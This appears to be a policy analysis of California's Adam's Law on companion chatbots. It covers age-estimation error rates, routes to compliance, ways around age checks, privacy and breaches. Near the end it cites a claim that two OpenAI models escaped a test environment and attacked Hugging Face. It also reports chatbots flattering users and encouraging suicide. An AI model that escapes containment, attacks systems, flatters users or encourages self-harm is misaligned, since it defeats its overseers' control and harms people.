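Face scans don't make mistakes equally across groups. Hanaoka and colleagues compared people by sex and by region of birth, which they used as a rough proxy for ethnicity. For NIST's middle algorithm, these shares of 17-year-olds passed a cut-off of 25:

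| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 16% | 6% |
| East Asia | 7% | 1.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 0.6% |

The samples are small, and the figure for East African girls has a margin of error of four percentage points either way. But most algorithms passed more girls than boys, and the most accurate algorithms had smaller gaps in absolute terms. Idemia's algorithm passed about 3% of the East African girls.

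So an operator could report that it catches 92% of 17-year-olds while missing about one in six East African girls. California's draft rules require companies to reduce known differences between groups, and a company using an algorithm on NIST's list would struggle to argue that it didn't know about those differences.

The Australian trial reached a more favorable conclusion. Its average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 years for the middle group and 3.01 years for those with the darkest skin. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a test from US employment law that allows differences of up to about 20%.

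That rule seems a poor fit here. An average error counts a guess two years too high the same as one two years too low, but only the first can cause a minor to be classed as an adult. Two groups could therefore have the same average error but very different numbers of minors mistaken for adults. The report suggests further work on false positives by skin tone and acknowledges that its sample included too few First Nations people to draw firm conclusions about them.

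### Raising the cut-off

A higher cut-off misses fewer minors and flags more adults. For NIST's middle algorithm, raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 7.8% to 1.8%, but increases the share of adults who need a second check from 10.3% to 17.7%.

The figures for adults assume equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71. A companion app probably has a much younger audience, so it would flag a larger share of its adults. A service for retirees could use a cut-off of 28 and send almost nobody to a second check, but an app popular with college students would send most of them to one at that cut-off.

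### Why many flagged users are adults

Percentages can hide how many people an error affects. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 8% of them minors. Its age check correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 10% of the adults for minors.

- Of 80,000 minors, the check catches 72,000 and misses 8,000.
- Of 920,000 adults, it clears 828,000 and flags 92,000.
- It flags 164,000 people in total, of whom 92,000, or 56%, are adults.

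Most of the users flagged as minors are adults, even though the check is right about 90% of each group, because adults far outnumber minors. If only 2% of users were minors, adults would make up 84% of those flagged. If 30% were minors, that share would fall to 21%.

An operator therefore shouldn't treat the number of flagged users as its number of minors, which in this example would roughly double the true figure. If the operator knows both error rates, it can calculate the true share from the flagged share. Let *p* be the share of minors among all users. The flagged share is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.164 gives *p* = 0.08, the correct 8%.

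The next table uses NIST's error rates instead of the invented ones. The assumed population is still 1,000,000 users, 8% of them minors. The minors are split equally among ages 14, 15, 16 and 17, and the adults are spread evenly from 18 to 71. Figures above 10,000 are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Face scan | Missed minors | Flagged adults | All flagged users | Adult share of flagged users |
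|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 8,000 | 92,000 | 164,000 | 56% |
| Lowest, cut-off 25 | 660 | 128,800 | 208,100 | 62% |
| Middle, cut-off 25 | 3,380 | 94,800 | 171,400 | 55% |
| Middle, cut-off 28 | 740 | 162,800 | 242,100 | 67% |
| Highest, cut-off 25 | 31,000 | 44,200 | 93,200 | 47% |

The algorithm that misses the most minors also mistakes the fewest adults for minors, because it overestimates almost everyone's age. An operator that chose the supplier with the fewest complaints from adult customers would therefore pick the one that misses the most minors.

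A younger audience would increase the number of adults flagged. If a fifth of the adults were aged 18 to 20, the middle algorithm with a cut-off of 25 would flag roughly 196,000 adults, about twice as many as in the table, and 72% of flagged users would be adults.

### How people get around checks

The simplest way to get around a face scan is to try again. NIST researchers ran age estimation on every frame of a one-minute video of a 58-year-old colleague, and the estimates moved up and down as he talked, smiled and took off his glasses. If a 17-year-old had an independent 7.8% chance of passing on each attempt, five attempts would give her a 33% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because the software consistently gives some people low age estimates. Still, an accuracy figure based on one photograph per person understates the risk on a service that allows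 unlimited attempts.

An operator can limit attempts at the age check, but it then has to keep a record of who failed. Rescorla and colleagues point out that the people in such a record are disproportionately children.

Other methods of evasion fall into a few broad groups:

- *Fake images.* Someone shows the camera an image of another face, or uses software to replace the camera's video with a fake.
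- *Borrowed proof.* A minor uses an adult's document, card, phone or account, with or without the adult's help.
- *A fresh start.* A user opens a new account, which leaves behavioral inference with no history to work from.
- *A hidden location.* A user makes it appear that she is somewhere with no age check.

Liveness checks are the main defense against images held up to a camera, and their results are mixed. In one widely reported case, someone defeated the check on the messaging platform Discord with a video game character that could change its expression on command. There is little independent evidence on how well age estimation resists such attacks. NIST's accuracy test doesn't cover them, and the Australian report's finding that suppliers are "actively mitigating adversarial threats" describes what suppliers are doing more than how well it works.

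Replacing the camera's video is harder to stop. The most effective defense is to accept images only from phones whose hardware and software can confirm that the video came from the real camera. Rescorla and colleagues note that this rules out checks in an ordinary web browser. That is a problem for California operators, because browser users are the most likely to lack an age signal and need a face scan. An operator could ask them to complete the scan on a phone, but this would exclude people who don't have a suitable one.

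Technology does little to stop adults from helping children evade age checks. Rescorla and colleagues cite Australian research in which 34% of parents and carers were willing to help children get around the country's minimum age of 16 for social media. Checking users' faces every time they opened the app would stop most account borrowing, but it would be far more intrusive.

How hard teenagers try to evade an age check will depend on what they lose by failing it. Rescorla and colleagues expect less evasion when a service gives minors safer settings than when it shuts them out, as long as the settings don't spoil the experience. Under Adam's Law, a teenager who fails the check can keep using a chatbot that admits children, but only with the default limits. A teenager who talks to the same companion every night has a strong reason to look for a way around those limits.

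### Adding a second check

A second check for users flagged by the face scan mainly helps adults, because it can clear the ones who were flagged. It can't find minors the scan has already passed, and it gives every flagged minor another chance to get through.

Suppose the operator asks flagged users for an identity document. In this example, whose rates are also invented, 80% of flagged adults pass, and 5% of flagged minors pass with someone else's document. The other flagged adults have no document, don't want to share it, or give up, so they are still misjudged as minors and receive the child protections.

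| Face scan | Missed minors after the scan | Missed minors after both checks | Flagged adults after the scan | Misjudged adults after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 8,000 | 11,600 | 92,000 | 18,400 |
| Middle, cut-off 25 | 3,380 | 7,200 | 94,800 | 19,000 |
| Middle, cut-off 28 | 740 | 4,700 | 162,800 | 32,600 |

In the first row, the second check reduces the share of adults misjudged from 10% to 2%, but it lets in another 3,600 minors. In the last row, about 84% of the missed minors got through the document check, so raising the cut-off beyond 28 would achieve very little. The operator would do more good by making borrowed documents harder to use.

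The choice of second check also affects who still cannot prove their age. Rescorla and colleagues warn against assuming that different checks fail independently. A woman who covers her face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a face scan or a document check that needs a selfie, but she could use a cryptographic credential or a records search instead. Rescorla and colleagues also recommend letting users choose among methods, since a fixed order can force someone through an intrusive check when a more private one would have worked.

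To reduce missed minors, an operator has to recheck the people who passed, and inference from conversations is most useful for this. In the example with invented rates, the face scan passes 8,000 minors and 828,000 adults. If a text classifier finds half of those minors and wrongly flags 1% of those adults, it flags 4,000 minors and 8,280 adults. Two-thirds of the people it flags are adults, despite the low error rate, because minors make up only about 1% of those who passed the scan.

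The operator could send these 12,280 users to the same document check. With all three checks, the operator would miss 7,800 minors and misclassify about 20,100 adults, compared with 8,000 minors and 92,000 adults using the face scan alone.

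## Applying the child protections to every user

An operator that gives everyone the child protections doesn't have to determine which users are minors, because a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old get the same chatbot. The protections are in two parts of Adam's Law, both of which GovBuddy reproduces. Section 21812(d) covers safety features, default limits and what the chatbot may say, and section 21813 covers advertising and personal data. The legislature wrote both for children with parents, so some of the rules work oddly for adults.

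### Memory, time and notifications

The law requires operators to switch off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. An operator may still keep information it needs to protect a child, identify the user, apply her preferences or configure her device. The app can therefore remember that a 40-year-old wants to be called Jo and answered in Spanish, but it can't use what she said about her divorce on Monday in a conversation on Tuesday.

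An operator can store old conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds to continue. It can apparently also leave the chatbot's memory on by default for them if it builds effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics. An operator that doesn't know which users are under 16 can't safely use either exception. Jo's chatbot might therefore remember less than a known 17-year-old's, and Jo would have to paste in yesterday's text to continue.

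The law doesn't specify how long a break must be between one-hour sessions, so an operator could probably require only a few minutes. The two-hour daily limit is harder to enforce, because someone using a website without an account could open a private window and start again at zero. Even an operator that never asks anyone's age therefore needs some way to recognize returning users.

Read literally, the ban on push notifications includes ones an adult has asked for, such as a nightly reminder to take her medication.

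### Crisis help, notices and data

The crisis protocol changes little for adults, because SB 243 already requires one for all users. The main addition is that an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the user a direct way to reach 988, the national crisis line. Few adults will have a linked parent, so the operator needs to build the connection to 988.

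The law doesn't specify whether the time limits still apply in a crisis. A hard stop after an hour could cut off a suicidal user mid-conversation. The limits cover only time with the chatbot, so an operator can and should keep the link to human counselors available after a user reaches the limit.

Adults would also get usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to an AI, in language suitable for a child. The operator must also actively promote its parental controls, which could mean inviting adults to link a parent's account.

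The limits on advertising and data probably cost the operator more than they cost its adult users:

- The operator can't show ads based on a user's activity across other companies' services, or target ads with personal information from the chat.
- It can show labeled ads based on age, approximate location, device and interests the user expresses in the current session. A man who mentions wanting hiking boots may see an ad for boots, but the operator can't use the debts he described last week.
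- It can't sell personal information from the chatbot. With few exceptions, it can use or share that information only to provide a requested service, protect safety or meet legal obligations.

The last rule is unclear about whether an operator may train new models on conversations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, but the final text doesn't contain one. An operator could argue that training maintains the service, but it would struggle to show that using everyone's conversations is "necessary" for that. An operator that applies the child protections to everyone would face this problem with adults' data too.

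### The 14 barred outputs

An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output, so a single reply of one of these kinds doesn't automatically break the law. The table groups the 14 kinds by purpose.

| Purpose | The chatbot must not | Main change for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Encourage self-harm, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others; try to diagnose or treat the user; discourage her from telling a professional or suitable adult about a concern | No personal medical or psychological assessment |
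| Sex and romance | Engage in obscene or sexual abuse material; depict anyone engaging in it; express or simulate romantic interest in the user | No romantic role-play with the chatbot |
| Emotional attachment | Claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion; claim a special understanding of the user; encourage reliance on it for emotional support; flatter excessively | A less intimate companion |
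| Time, money and secrecy | Discourage breaks or urge frequent returns; ask for spending to maintain the relationship; carry ads that break the advertising rules; encourage the user to evade parental controls or hide her use | Less sales pressure |

*Romance.* The ban on romantic interest in the user covers simulated interest, so a company can't avoid it by calling the conversation a game. A chatbot could still help an adult write a love story about two invented characters, but it couldn't play the user's boyfriend. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that some companion apps charge for intimacy. A company that sells romantic companions can't realistically choose to treat every user as a minor, since the bans would probably apply even to users it knows are adults.

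The law bars chatbots from encouraging reliance but still allows them to offer emotional support. A chatbot may listen to a widower and respond kindly, as long as it doesn't tell him that he needs nobody else, that it understands him as no one else could, or that it missed him. The legislature did not ban simulated friendship, although CFT, a teachers' union, had asked it to do so for children.

The ban on excessive praise would probably improve the product for many adults. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan is better off not being told it's brilliant. But the law doesn't define "excessive", and an operator would have to set one standard for both a nervous 13-year-old and a novelist who wants harsh criticism.

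*Health.* Adults could lose useful health advice. Jo could ask about the common causes of a rash, but the chatbot shouldn't conclude that hers is eczema and recommend a cream. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early draft didn't separate diagnosis and treatment from general wellness suggestions, and the final text doesn't either. The only exception is for chatbots regulated as medical devices. The ban on encouraging alcohol could have a similar but smaller effect, since a cautious operator might stop its chatbot from suggesting a wine to go with dinner.

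These rules protect adults only weakly because Adam's Law ties its penalties and private suits to affected children. An adult whose chatbot flatters her or pretends to love her has no claim under the law. An operator therefore has a much stronger financial reason to keep the protections for users who might be children than for those it knows are adults.

### How an adult gets the limits lifted

An adult whose account has no linked parent is restricted to a chatbot with limited memory and two hours of use a day until the operator has actual knowledge that she isn't a child. If she uses the app, her phone's age signal should be enough. On the website, she has to prove her age, and a facial age estimate might not count. In theory, her own mother could link a parent account, because the law's definition of a parent doesn't mention the child's age.

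Adam's Law doesn't tell an operator how to confirm that a parent account belongs to a parent, or even to an adult. So a 15-year-old could open a second account in her father's name and lift her own limits. An operator that wants to prevent this has to check the ages of people who claim to be parents.

Users who want memory or longer sessions therefore still have to take an age check, although fewer people have to take one. The earlier hypothetical service has a million users, 8% of them minors, and a check that gets 10% of each group wrong. In this example, nobody sends an age signal, 30% of each group ask for the limits to be lifted, and passing the check counts as actual knowledge.

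| | Everyone checked | Everyone protected, checks on request |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Minors who pass | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| What those minors get | The full adult product | Memory and longer sessions, with outputs still barred |
| Adults who keep the default limits | 92,000 | 671,600 |

Protecting everyone reduces both the number of minors who get past the check and what they gain by doing so. But about seven times as many adults stay under the limits, most of them because they never asked to have them lifted. If minors were keener than adults to ask, the advantage of protecting everyone would shrink. If every minor asked, 8,000 would pass the check, though the chatbot still couldn't flirt with them.

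### Whether the protections work

The evidence is strongest on flattery. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarizes a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people's answers. Even one exchange with a chatbot that took their side left participants surer that they had been right and less willing to accept responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants trusted these chatbots more and wanted to keep using them.

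The findings are a good reason to protect adults as well as children, but they support a broader rule than the one California adopted. An earlier version of the bill targeted "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined partly by whether they validated the user's preferences to increase engagement. Business groups called that subjective and vague, and the final text refers only to praise and flattery. It may not cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a man that he was right to lie to his wife.

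Notices that the chatbot is an AI seem less likely to help, because many attached users already seem to know it. The committee's analysis quotes a paper by Fraser and colleagues, which describes emerging research in which users often know that a companion isn't a person and still find the relationship meaningful. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, also warned that chatbots' design conveys a misleading "humanness" despite reminders within the product.

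The argument for switching off memory is mostly theoretical. Dohnány and colleagues, whom the committee also quotes, describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a vulnerable person's mistaken beliefs and the person's replies push the chatbot further in the same direction. They warn that greater personalization may make this worse. Memory could carry the loop from one day to the next, but the loop can also develop within one long conversation, where only the time limit would interrupt it.

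Neither Assembly committee's analysis cites a trial of a one-hour session limit, a two-hour daily limit or break reminders. TechNet pointed out that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether its requirements, which included break reminders every three hours, were working. Ellison's report calls overuse and addiction primary risks of personalized chatbots, which is a reason to try time limits, but it doesn't show that two hours is the right limit or that someone locked out of one chatbot won't open another.

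The number of people the limits would affect is also hard to estimate. Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that users spend an average of 93 minutes a day with AI chatbots, a figure from the legislators' news release. An average doesn't show how many people exceed the two-hour limit. If nine people each spend 50 minutes a day and a tenth person spends eight hours, the average is 93 minutes and one person in ten is over the limit. The average is also 93 minutes if six people each spend 125 minutes and four each spend 45, but then six in ten are over the limit.

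The figure also can't apply to teenagers in general, since the committee reports that only 11% of them use companion chatbots daily. An operator can get a much better estimate from its own logs, and should do so before deciding whether to determine every user's age or protect all users as minors.

### The case for covering adults

Chatbots may have contributed to the deaths of adults as well as children. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary describes a Belgian man with severe climate anxiety who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself. In July 2025 a 23-year-old Texan died by suicide after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, which encouraged him, according to a lawsuit. A one-hour limit could have interrupted that conversation, although nobody can know whether it would have saved him.

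The number of people at risk may be large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 560,000 of OpenAI's weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, according to the company's data. The figure doesn't show that chatbots caused those symptoms, and it isn't limited to minors.

Some of the arguments made on children's behalf apply equally to adults. In an April 2026 letter, the University of San Diego's Children's Advocacy Institute objected that chatbots trick children into believing they have an understanding friend. The letter quoted Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as saying that it wants to discourage emotional dependency, but Anthropic was writing about its users in general.

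The other main argument for protecting everyone is that it covers children whom an age check would miss. This is largely true of the barred outputs, which are barred whatever age the operator believes a user to be, but a child can escape the default limits with a false adult signal or a fake parent account.

Oakland Privacy asked that the bill cover all users, but its request adds little to this case because the committee's analysis mentions it in one sentence, without the group's reasons.

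California had already used the same idea in privacy law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that most child privacy laws let a company treat everyone as an adult until it knows otherwise, while the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code reversed this for services that children are likely to use. According to Orrick, the current version of the code, signed the same day as Adam's Law, also lets companies choose between estimating users' ages and giving everyone children's privacy protections.

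The comparison supports applying only some of the child protections to every user. Adults lose very little when a company stops selling their data, but much more when it stops their conversations after an hour.

### The case against

TechNet called the June draft's time limits, notification rules and memory default a "one-size-fits-all approach to a diverse product category". It argued that such limits may suit some products but not every companion chatbot, and preferred to let each operator set limits based on its own risk assessment.

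TechNet objected to the rules for children, but its objection is stronger for adults. A programmer who uses a general assistant throughout the workday would reach the daily limit before lunch, and the next morning the assistant would have no memory of the project. The law exempts chatbots supplied exclusively for staff, so her employer could avoid this by providing one, but a freelancer has no employer to do so. The limits wouldn't make the programmer safer, since she isn't using the chatbot for companionship.

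The protections could also take away something that helps people. Fraser and colleagues note that users turn to companions during illness, grief or stress, or when they have little access to human support, and that chatbots often complement their relationships with other people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But 3% of a large user base is many people, and some of them may have needed the chatbot after reaching the two-hour limit.

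There is therefore a good case for extending the crisis protocol, the data limits and the bans on manipulation to adults, but a poor one for extending the limits on time and memory. Subdivision (b) of section 21811 requires an operator that doesn't determine ages to apply all these protections together. An operator that does determine ages can choose to give adults only the ones that make sense for them.

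### Discord's attempt at teenage settings by default

In 2026, the messaging platform Discord planned a similar system, which would treat accounts as teenagers' by default and give the full service only to confirmed adults. The company delayed the rollout over privacy concerns, according to Telecompaper's *Discord rolls out age checks with new verification options*, and later published a post about what it "got wrong". A co-founder apologized. The revised system still drew criticism in September, as in the GamesRadar+ headline *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway*.

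Discord's revised age verification policy is meant to go unnoticed by most adults. Discord estimates each user's age group from signals such as the account's age and the kinds of servers, or group chat communities, the user belongs to. It expects that more than 90% of users will never be asked to confirm their age. The others can use a credit card, their app store or a service called AgeKey, and Discord no longer relies on collecting face scans or identity documents. Washenko (2026), in *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*, likewise describes these confirmation options as focused on privacy.

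The reported objections were mainly about the checks adults would need to pass, rather than the teenage settings. A chatbot operator that protects everyone should expect the same complaint from adults who want their memory and time back. The complaint would probably be louder, because the operator would be removing features they use every day.

An operator that applies the child protections to everyone would also have trouble copying Discord, which spares most adults a visible check by estimating age from account history. Such an estimate gives only a probability that someone is an adult, which may fall short of the "actual knowledge" the operator needs to lift the default limits. The estimate is more likely to meet the "reasonable determination" standard, which applies to operators that determine every user's age. An operator that wanted to spare most adults a visible check would therefore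 do better to determine ages from the start.

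## What each route costs in privacy

Age checks pose a particular privacy risk on a chatbot because the company that learns who a user is may also hold months of her conversations about health, sex or family. An age signal adds little to what the company knows, but an identity document can link her legal name to those conversations. Protecting all users as minors avoids many age checks, but the company still has to monitor everyone's conversations for signs of a crisis.

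### Who sees the data

| Evidence of age | Who receives what | Deadline for deletion | Link to the user's chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age signal | The operating system company holds an age or birth date; the operator gets an age range | None in the Digital Age Assurance Act | The range is stored with the account, without a name |
| Face scan | A checking company gets an image, unless the scan runs entirely on the phone | Immediately after use, under SB 976 | Possible if the checking company keeps the image with an account number |
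| Identity document | A checking company gets a name, address, document number and photo | Immediately after use, under SB 976 | A legal name, if anyone keeps the document with the account |
| Inference from conversations | The operator analyzes chats it already holds | None for the chats | The chats are themselves the evidence |

The Digital Age Assurance Act bars the operating system company and the app's developer from sharing a signal with third parties for purposes the Act doesn't require. But the signed text on GovBuddy doesn't limit how long a developer may keep the signal.

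A series of stored signals can also reveal more than an age range. If an app requests a signal every day and receives "16 to 17" on 3 March and "18 and over" on 4 March, the operator knows the user's exact birth date. If the app requests one every three months, the operator learns the date only to within three months, but some users will wait up to three months after turning 18 to get the adult product.

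The main privacy question with face scans is whether the image leaves the phone. Discord told users that it never does. But Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, cited an archived page on which Discord told some British users that Persona, an identity-checking company, would store their information for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the company deletes the data immediately after each check. Persona also checks ages for OpenAI, so the discrepancy matters for chatbots too. Storing the data for seven days would be hard to reconcile with SB 976's requirement to delete it immediately.

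Researchers also found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible on a server. The files described 269 kinds of check, including searches for a person's face on watchlists. Song replied that the files were software already on users' devices, and that each client chooses which checks it needs. If that is right, nobody's documents leaked. An operator should still have a contract that limits its supplier to checking age.

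Inferring users' ages from their chats requires no upload from them and no other company, but it gives the operator a reason to analyze the most private information it has. SB 976's deletion rule offers little protection because it applies to information collected "for the purpose of determining a user's age", and the operator collected the chats to provide the chatbot. The operator might have to delete its notes on why a user seems to be 15, but it could keep the conversations.

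### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed user data through 5CA, its customer support contractor. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimated that they may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, which 5CA had used to review appeals about age. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek. At least one figure is probably wrong, since together they imply almost 29 photos per user. The hackers had reason to exaggerate because they wanted a ransom, and Discord had reason to prefer a low count.

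The exposed data also included names, usernames, email addresses and messages to support staff. The breach did not affect passwords or ordinary Discord conversations. But a stolen support ticket could connect a legal name to a username. If the ticket came from a companion chatbot, anyone who later obtained that user's chats would know whose they were.

The appeals process was the weak point because it put identity photos into a customer support system that an outside company could access. If 5CA or Discord had deleted each photo once staff decided the appeal, the intruder would have found only the photos from open cases. Letting people appeal without a document would have further reduced the number of photos exposed.

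A much larger breach came to light on 1 September 2026. Krebs (2026) reported in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. Krebs traced scans to a Hertz car rental desk and a cannabis dispensary, and from there to IDScan.net, a company that checks documents for businesses. His own record contained six images of his license, including infrared and ultraviolet scans.

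IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but instructed search engines not to list the page, according to Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (2026). The company said it learned of the breach on or around the day Krebs published his report. It now faces several lawsuits and an FBI inquiry.

Faster deletion might not have prevented much of this theft. The sellers claimed to have copied new data continuously for over a year, and the number of licenses for sale grew by nearly 400,000 in one day. At that rate, a year of copying would yield roughly 146 million licenses, close to the entire collection, though some of that day's additions may have been older scans. If the hackers took scans as they arrived, deleting them a day later would have protected few people. If the scanner had read the birth date itself and sent only a yes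 or no to the cloud, there would have been no licenses in the cloud to steal.

In *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, McConvey (2026) expected the breach to renew debate about encrypted vaults and replacing raw images with tokens. Encryption would help only if the intruder couldn't also get the keys. In an earlier article, *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (2026), McConvey saw a stronger case for digital credentials that protect privacy.

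Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that even credentials based on zero-knowledge proofs require an earlier identity check, which hackers can target. The European Union's age verification app, for example, requires a government ID or similar credential at setup. Kolas also expects AI to make such attacks more dangerous, and cites two OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face.

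That objection applies most strongly to a new company that collects documents to issue credentials, and much less to a motor vehicle department, because the department already has the records it needs.

### The limits on using and keeping age data

SB 976 limits how a company may use and keep information it collects to determine a user's age (FindLaw, *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, 2025). The company may use the information only to comply with that law or "another applicable law". It must delete the information immediately after determining the user's age, except as necessary to comply with state or federal law.

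These limits are in subdivision (b) of section 27001, while Adam's Law refers only to a subparagraph of subdivision (a). A company that offers only a chatbot could therefore argue that it must follow SB 976's standard for determining age but not its deletion rule. This argument seems weak because the deletion rule covers information collected "pursuant to this chapter", and Adam's Law calls for a determination under a provision of that chapter.

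The deletion rule has a clearer gap on the all-users route. If an adult sends her license to turn on the chatbot's memory, the operator is seeking "actual knowledge" under Adam's Law, and SB 976 doesn't seem to apply. The operator must give her section 21813's protections against selling or misusing her data, but that section sets no deletion deadline. On the age-determination route, SB 976 should require the operator to delete an adult's license, but section 21813 protects only children. A careful operator would apply both sets of limits to everyone.

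Section 561(e) of the Attorney General's draft rules would require a company to collect no more data than it needs, use industry-standard security, and delete the data as soon as it has complied, according to the California Department of Justice. The draft also drops the statute's words "another applicable law". If that forced companies to repeat age checks for other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum warned, each repeat would create another image that could leak.

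### Deleting evidence that an operator may need

An operator that deletes everything immediately can't show a regulator why it treated someone as an adult. The draft rules also require operators to hear appeals, but that duty is in section 564, and section 561(e), read literally, allows them to keep data only for as long as they need it to comply with section 561. The statute's exception for legal compliance is broader and should cover appeals.

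An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping a record of the check but not the image. The record would contain the account number, date, method, software version, cut-off and result. Hackers who stole it might learn when an account passed a face scan, but they wouldn't get the image. A user can also appeal without the original selfie by submitting new information.

Deleting the images from age checks makes some questions impossible to answer. If a mother reports that her son passed with his brother's license, the operator can't re-examine the image, but it can ask the son to take a new check.

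Operators could create a worse privacy problem by handling audits carelessly. An operator must give its auditor all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit and keep it for as long as the chatbot is deployed plus five years. An operator that put users' licenses in its audit files would therefore store them for years. Test results and deletion logs should normally be enough, and Adam's Law lets an operator protect privacy by restricting what auditors copy or remove.

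### Who bears the cost

About 15 million adult US citizens have no driver's license, and 2.6 million have no government photo ID of any kind, according to figures that EFF (2025) sent to the Attorney General. EFF also cited more than 34.5 million who have neither a license nor a state ID card with their current name and address, but that figure overstates the difficulty of proving age, because a card with an old address still has the right birth date. Showing a valid document can also reveal private information besides age. EFF reported that 43% of transgender Americans lack identity documents that correctly reflect their name or gender, so a transgender woman might have to disclose her former name to prove she is 30.

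The alternatives also exclude people. Nearly a fifth of US households have no credit card, and face analysis often fails for people with facial differences. The draft rules would let an operator offer only a document check and a face scan, so someone with a facial difference and no ID could have no usable check.

When an operator determines every user's age, an adult who can't prove hers gets a child's protections if the operator admits children and loses access to the chatbot if it doesn't. Protecting all users as minors is better for her, since she can use the chatbot on the same terms as everyone else who hasn't asked for adult access.

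People who need anonymity may refuse to send documents even if they have them. A woman planning to leave a violent husband has good reason not to link her license to an account where she discusses the plan. EFF (2026) argued that anonymity is essential for people who fear retaliation. It also pointed out that people in low-income households may share a device, in which case the age signal describes only one of them.

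Some young people worry that the operator will contact their parents. SB 976's draft rules would require a company to get a minor's permission before asking a parent for consent, partly because of comments about LGBTQ+ children whose families might cut them off from information and support. Adam's Law has no such rule, although its crisis protocol excludes notifying a linked parent when that would risk serious harm to the child.

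Section 21812.5 lacks that exception. The section applies when the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", a phrase that could describe how the operator knows or what caused the harm. The operator must then notify a parent "if practicable", apparently even if no parent has linked an account. If a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that he cut himself badly after his father threatened him for being gay, the operator could argue that notifying the father isn't practicable, or try to reach another parent. It would be safer for the legislature to copy the exception into this section.

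Nobody can adjust the limits for children who have no parent able to link an account. EFF raised this concern about parental consent for foster children in group homes. Adam's Law defines a parent more narrowly than the draft rules do. A grandmother raising a 15-year-old counts as a parent under the draft rules, but under Adam's Law she counts only if she is the teenager's legal guardian.

### What the all-users route still collects

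An operator that protects all users as minors can let people talk to its chatbot without learning their names or ages, and in that respect this route is clearly better for privacy. But switching off the chatbot's memory doesn't necessarily erase past conversations. The law's signed text, as posted on GovBuddy, stops the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations but doesn't require the company to delete them from its servers.

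Crisis detection also reduces privacy, since it requires software to analyze what people write. The all-users route is only partly the cause, because SB 243 already requires a crisis protocol for every user. The software can analyze each message during the conversation and store nothing unless it finds a risk.

If an operator has notified a parent about a crisis, or knows of a child's death or serious self-harm, section 21812.5 requires it to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, in an exportable form. The operator can't delete the child's account during that time, so a 17-year-old who asks for his account to be deleted could have to wait until he is 20. The section also leaves intact any right a parent has under the state's general privacy law to request the child's data.

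These records could help a family learn what happened and prove its case in court. They would also be among the most damaging records a hacker could steal, so an operator should encrypt them separately, restrict access, and delete them once the law allows.

It is unclear whether section 21812.5 applies to an all-users operator. If it does, the operator may not know which of its users are children, so a cautious company would preserve the records of everyone it doesn't know to be an adult. Suppose one in 1,000 users, regardless of age, has a conversation of the kind the section covers each year. A service with a million users, 8% of them minors, would then preserve records about 80 children and as many as 920 adults.

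The all-users route could lead an operator to collect more identity documents than determining every user's age would. In the earlier example with a million users and no age signals, a typical face scan with a cut-off of 25 flagged 171,400 people, whom the operator then asked for a document. The all-users route requires no face scans, but if 30% of users ask for longer sessions or memory, and the operator accepts only documents as proof of "actual knowledge", it will ask 300,000 people for one. The operator would ask fewer people for documents on the all-users route only if less than about 17% of users asked for those features. Accepting age signals and cryptographic credentials would reduce the number on either route.

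### Whether age signals reveal anything new

In November 2025, EPIC recommended something close to the all-users route for social media. Companies would turn off the regulated features for everyone and check the age only of people who asked to turn them on. EPIC also argued that privacy should come before accuracy, because an adult can correct a mistaken result by trying another method but can't undo the harm from an invasive check.

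EPIC's argument is convincing for adults mistaken for minors but less so for minors mistaken for adults, since a 15-year-old has no reason to correct the mistake. The mistake matters less on the route that protects all users as minors, because she keeps most of the protections.

EFF objects to the age signal itself. It argues that the Digital Age Assurance Act makes device companies store more sensitive data, which someone could misuse or expose, and forces people to give an age even to use a dictionary or map app. The trade group CCIA (2026) is also concerned about mandates that lead people to hand over identity documents or biometric data.

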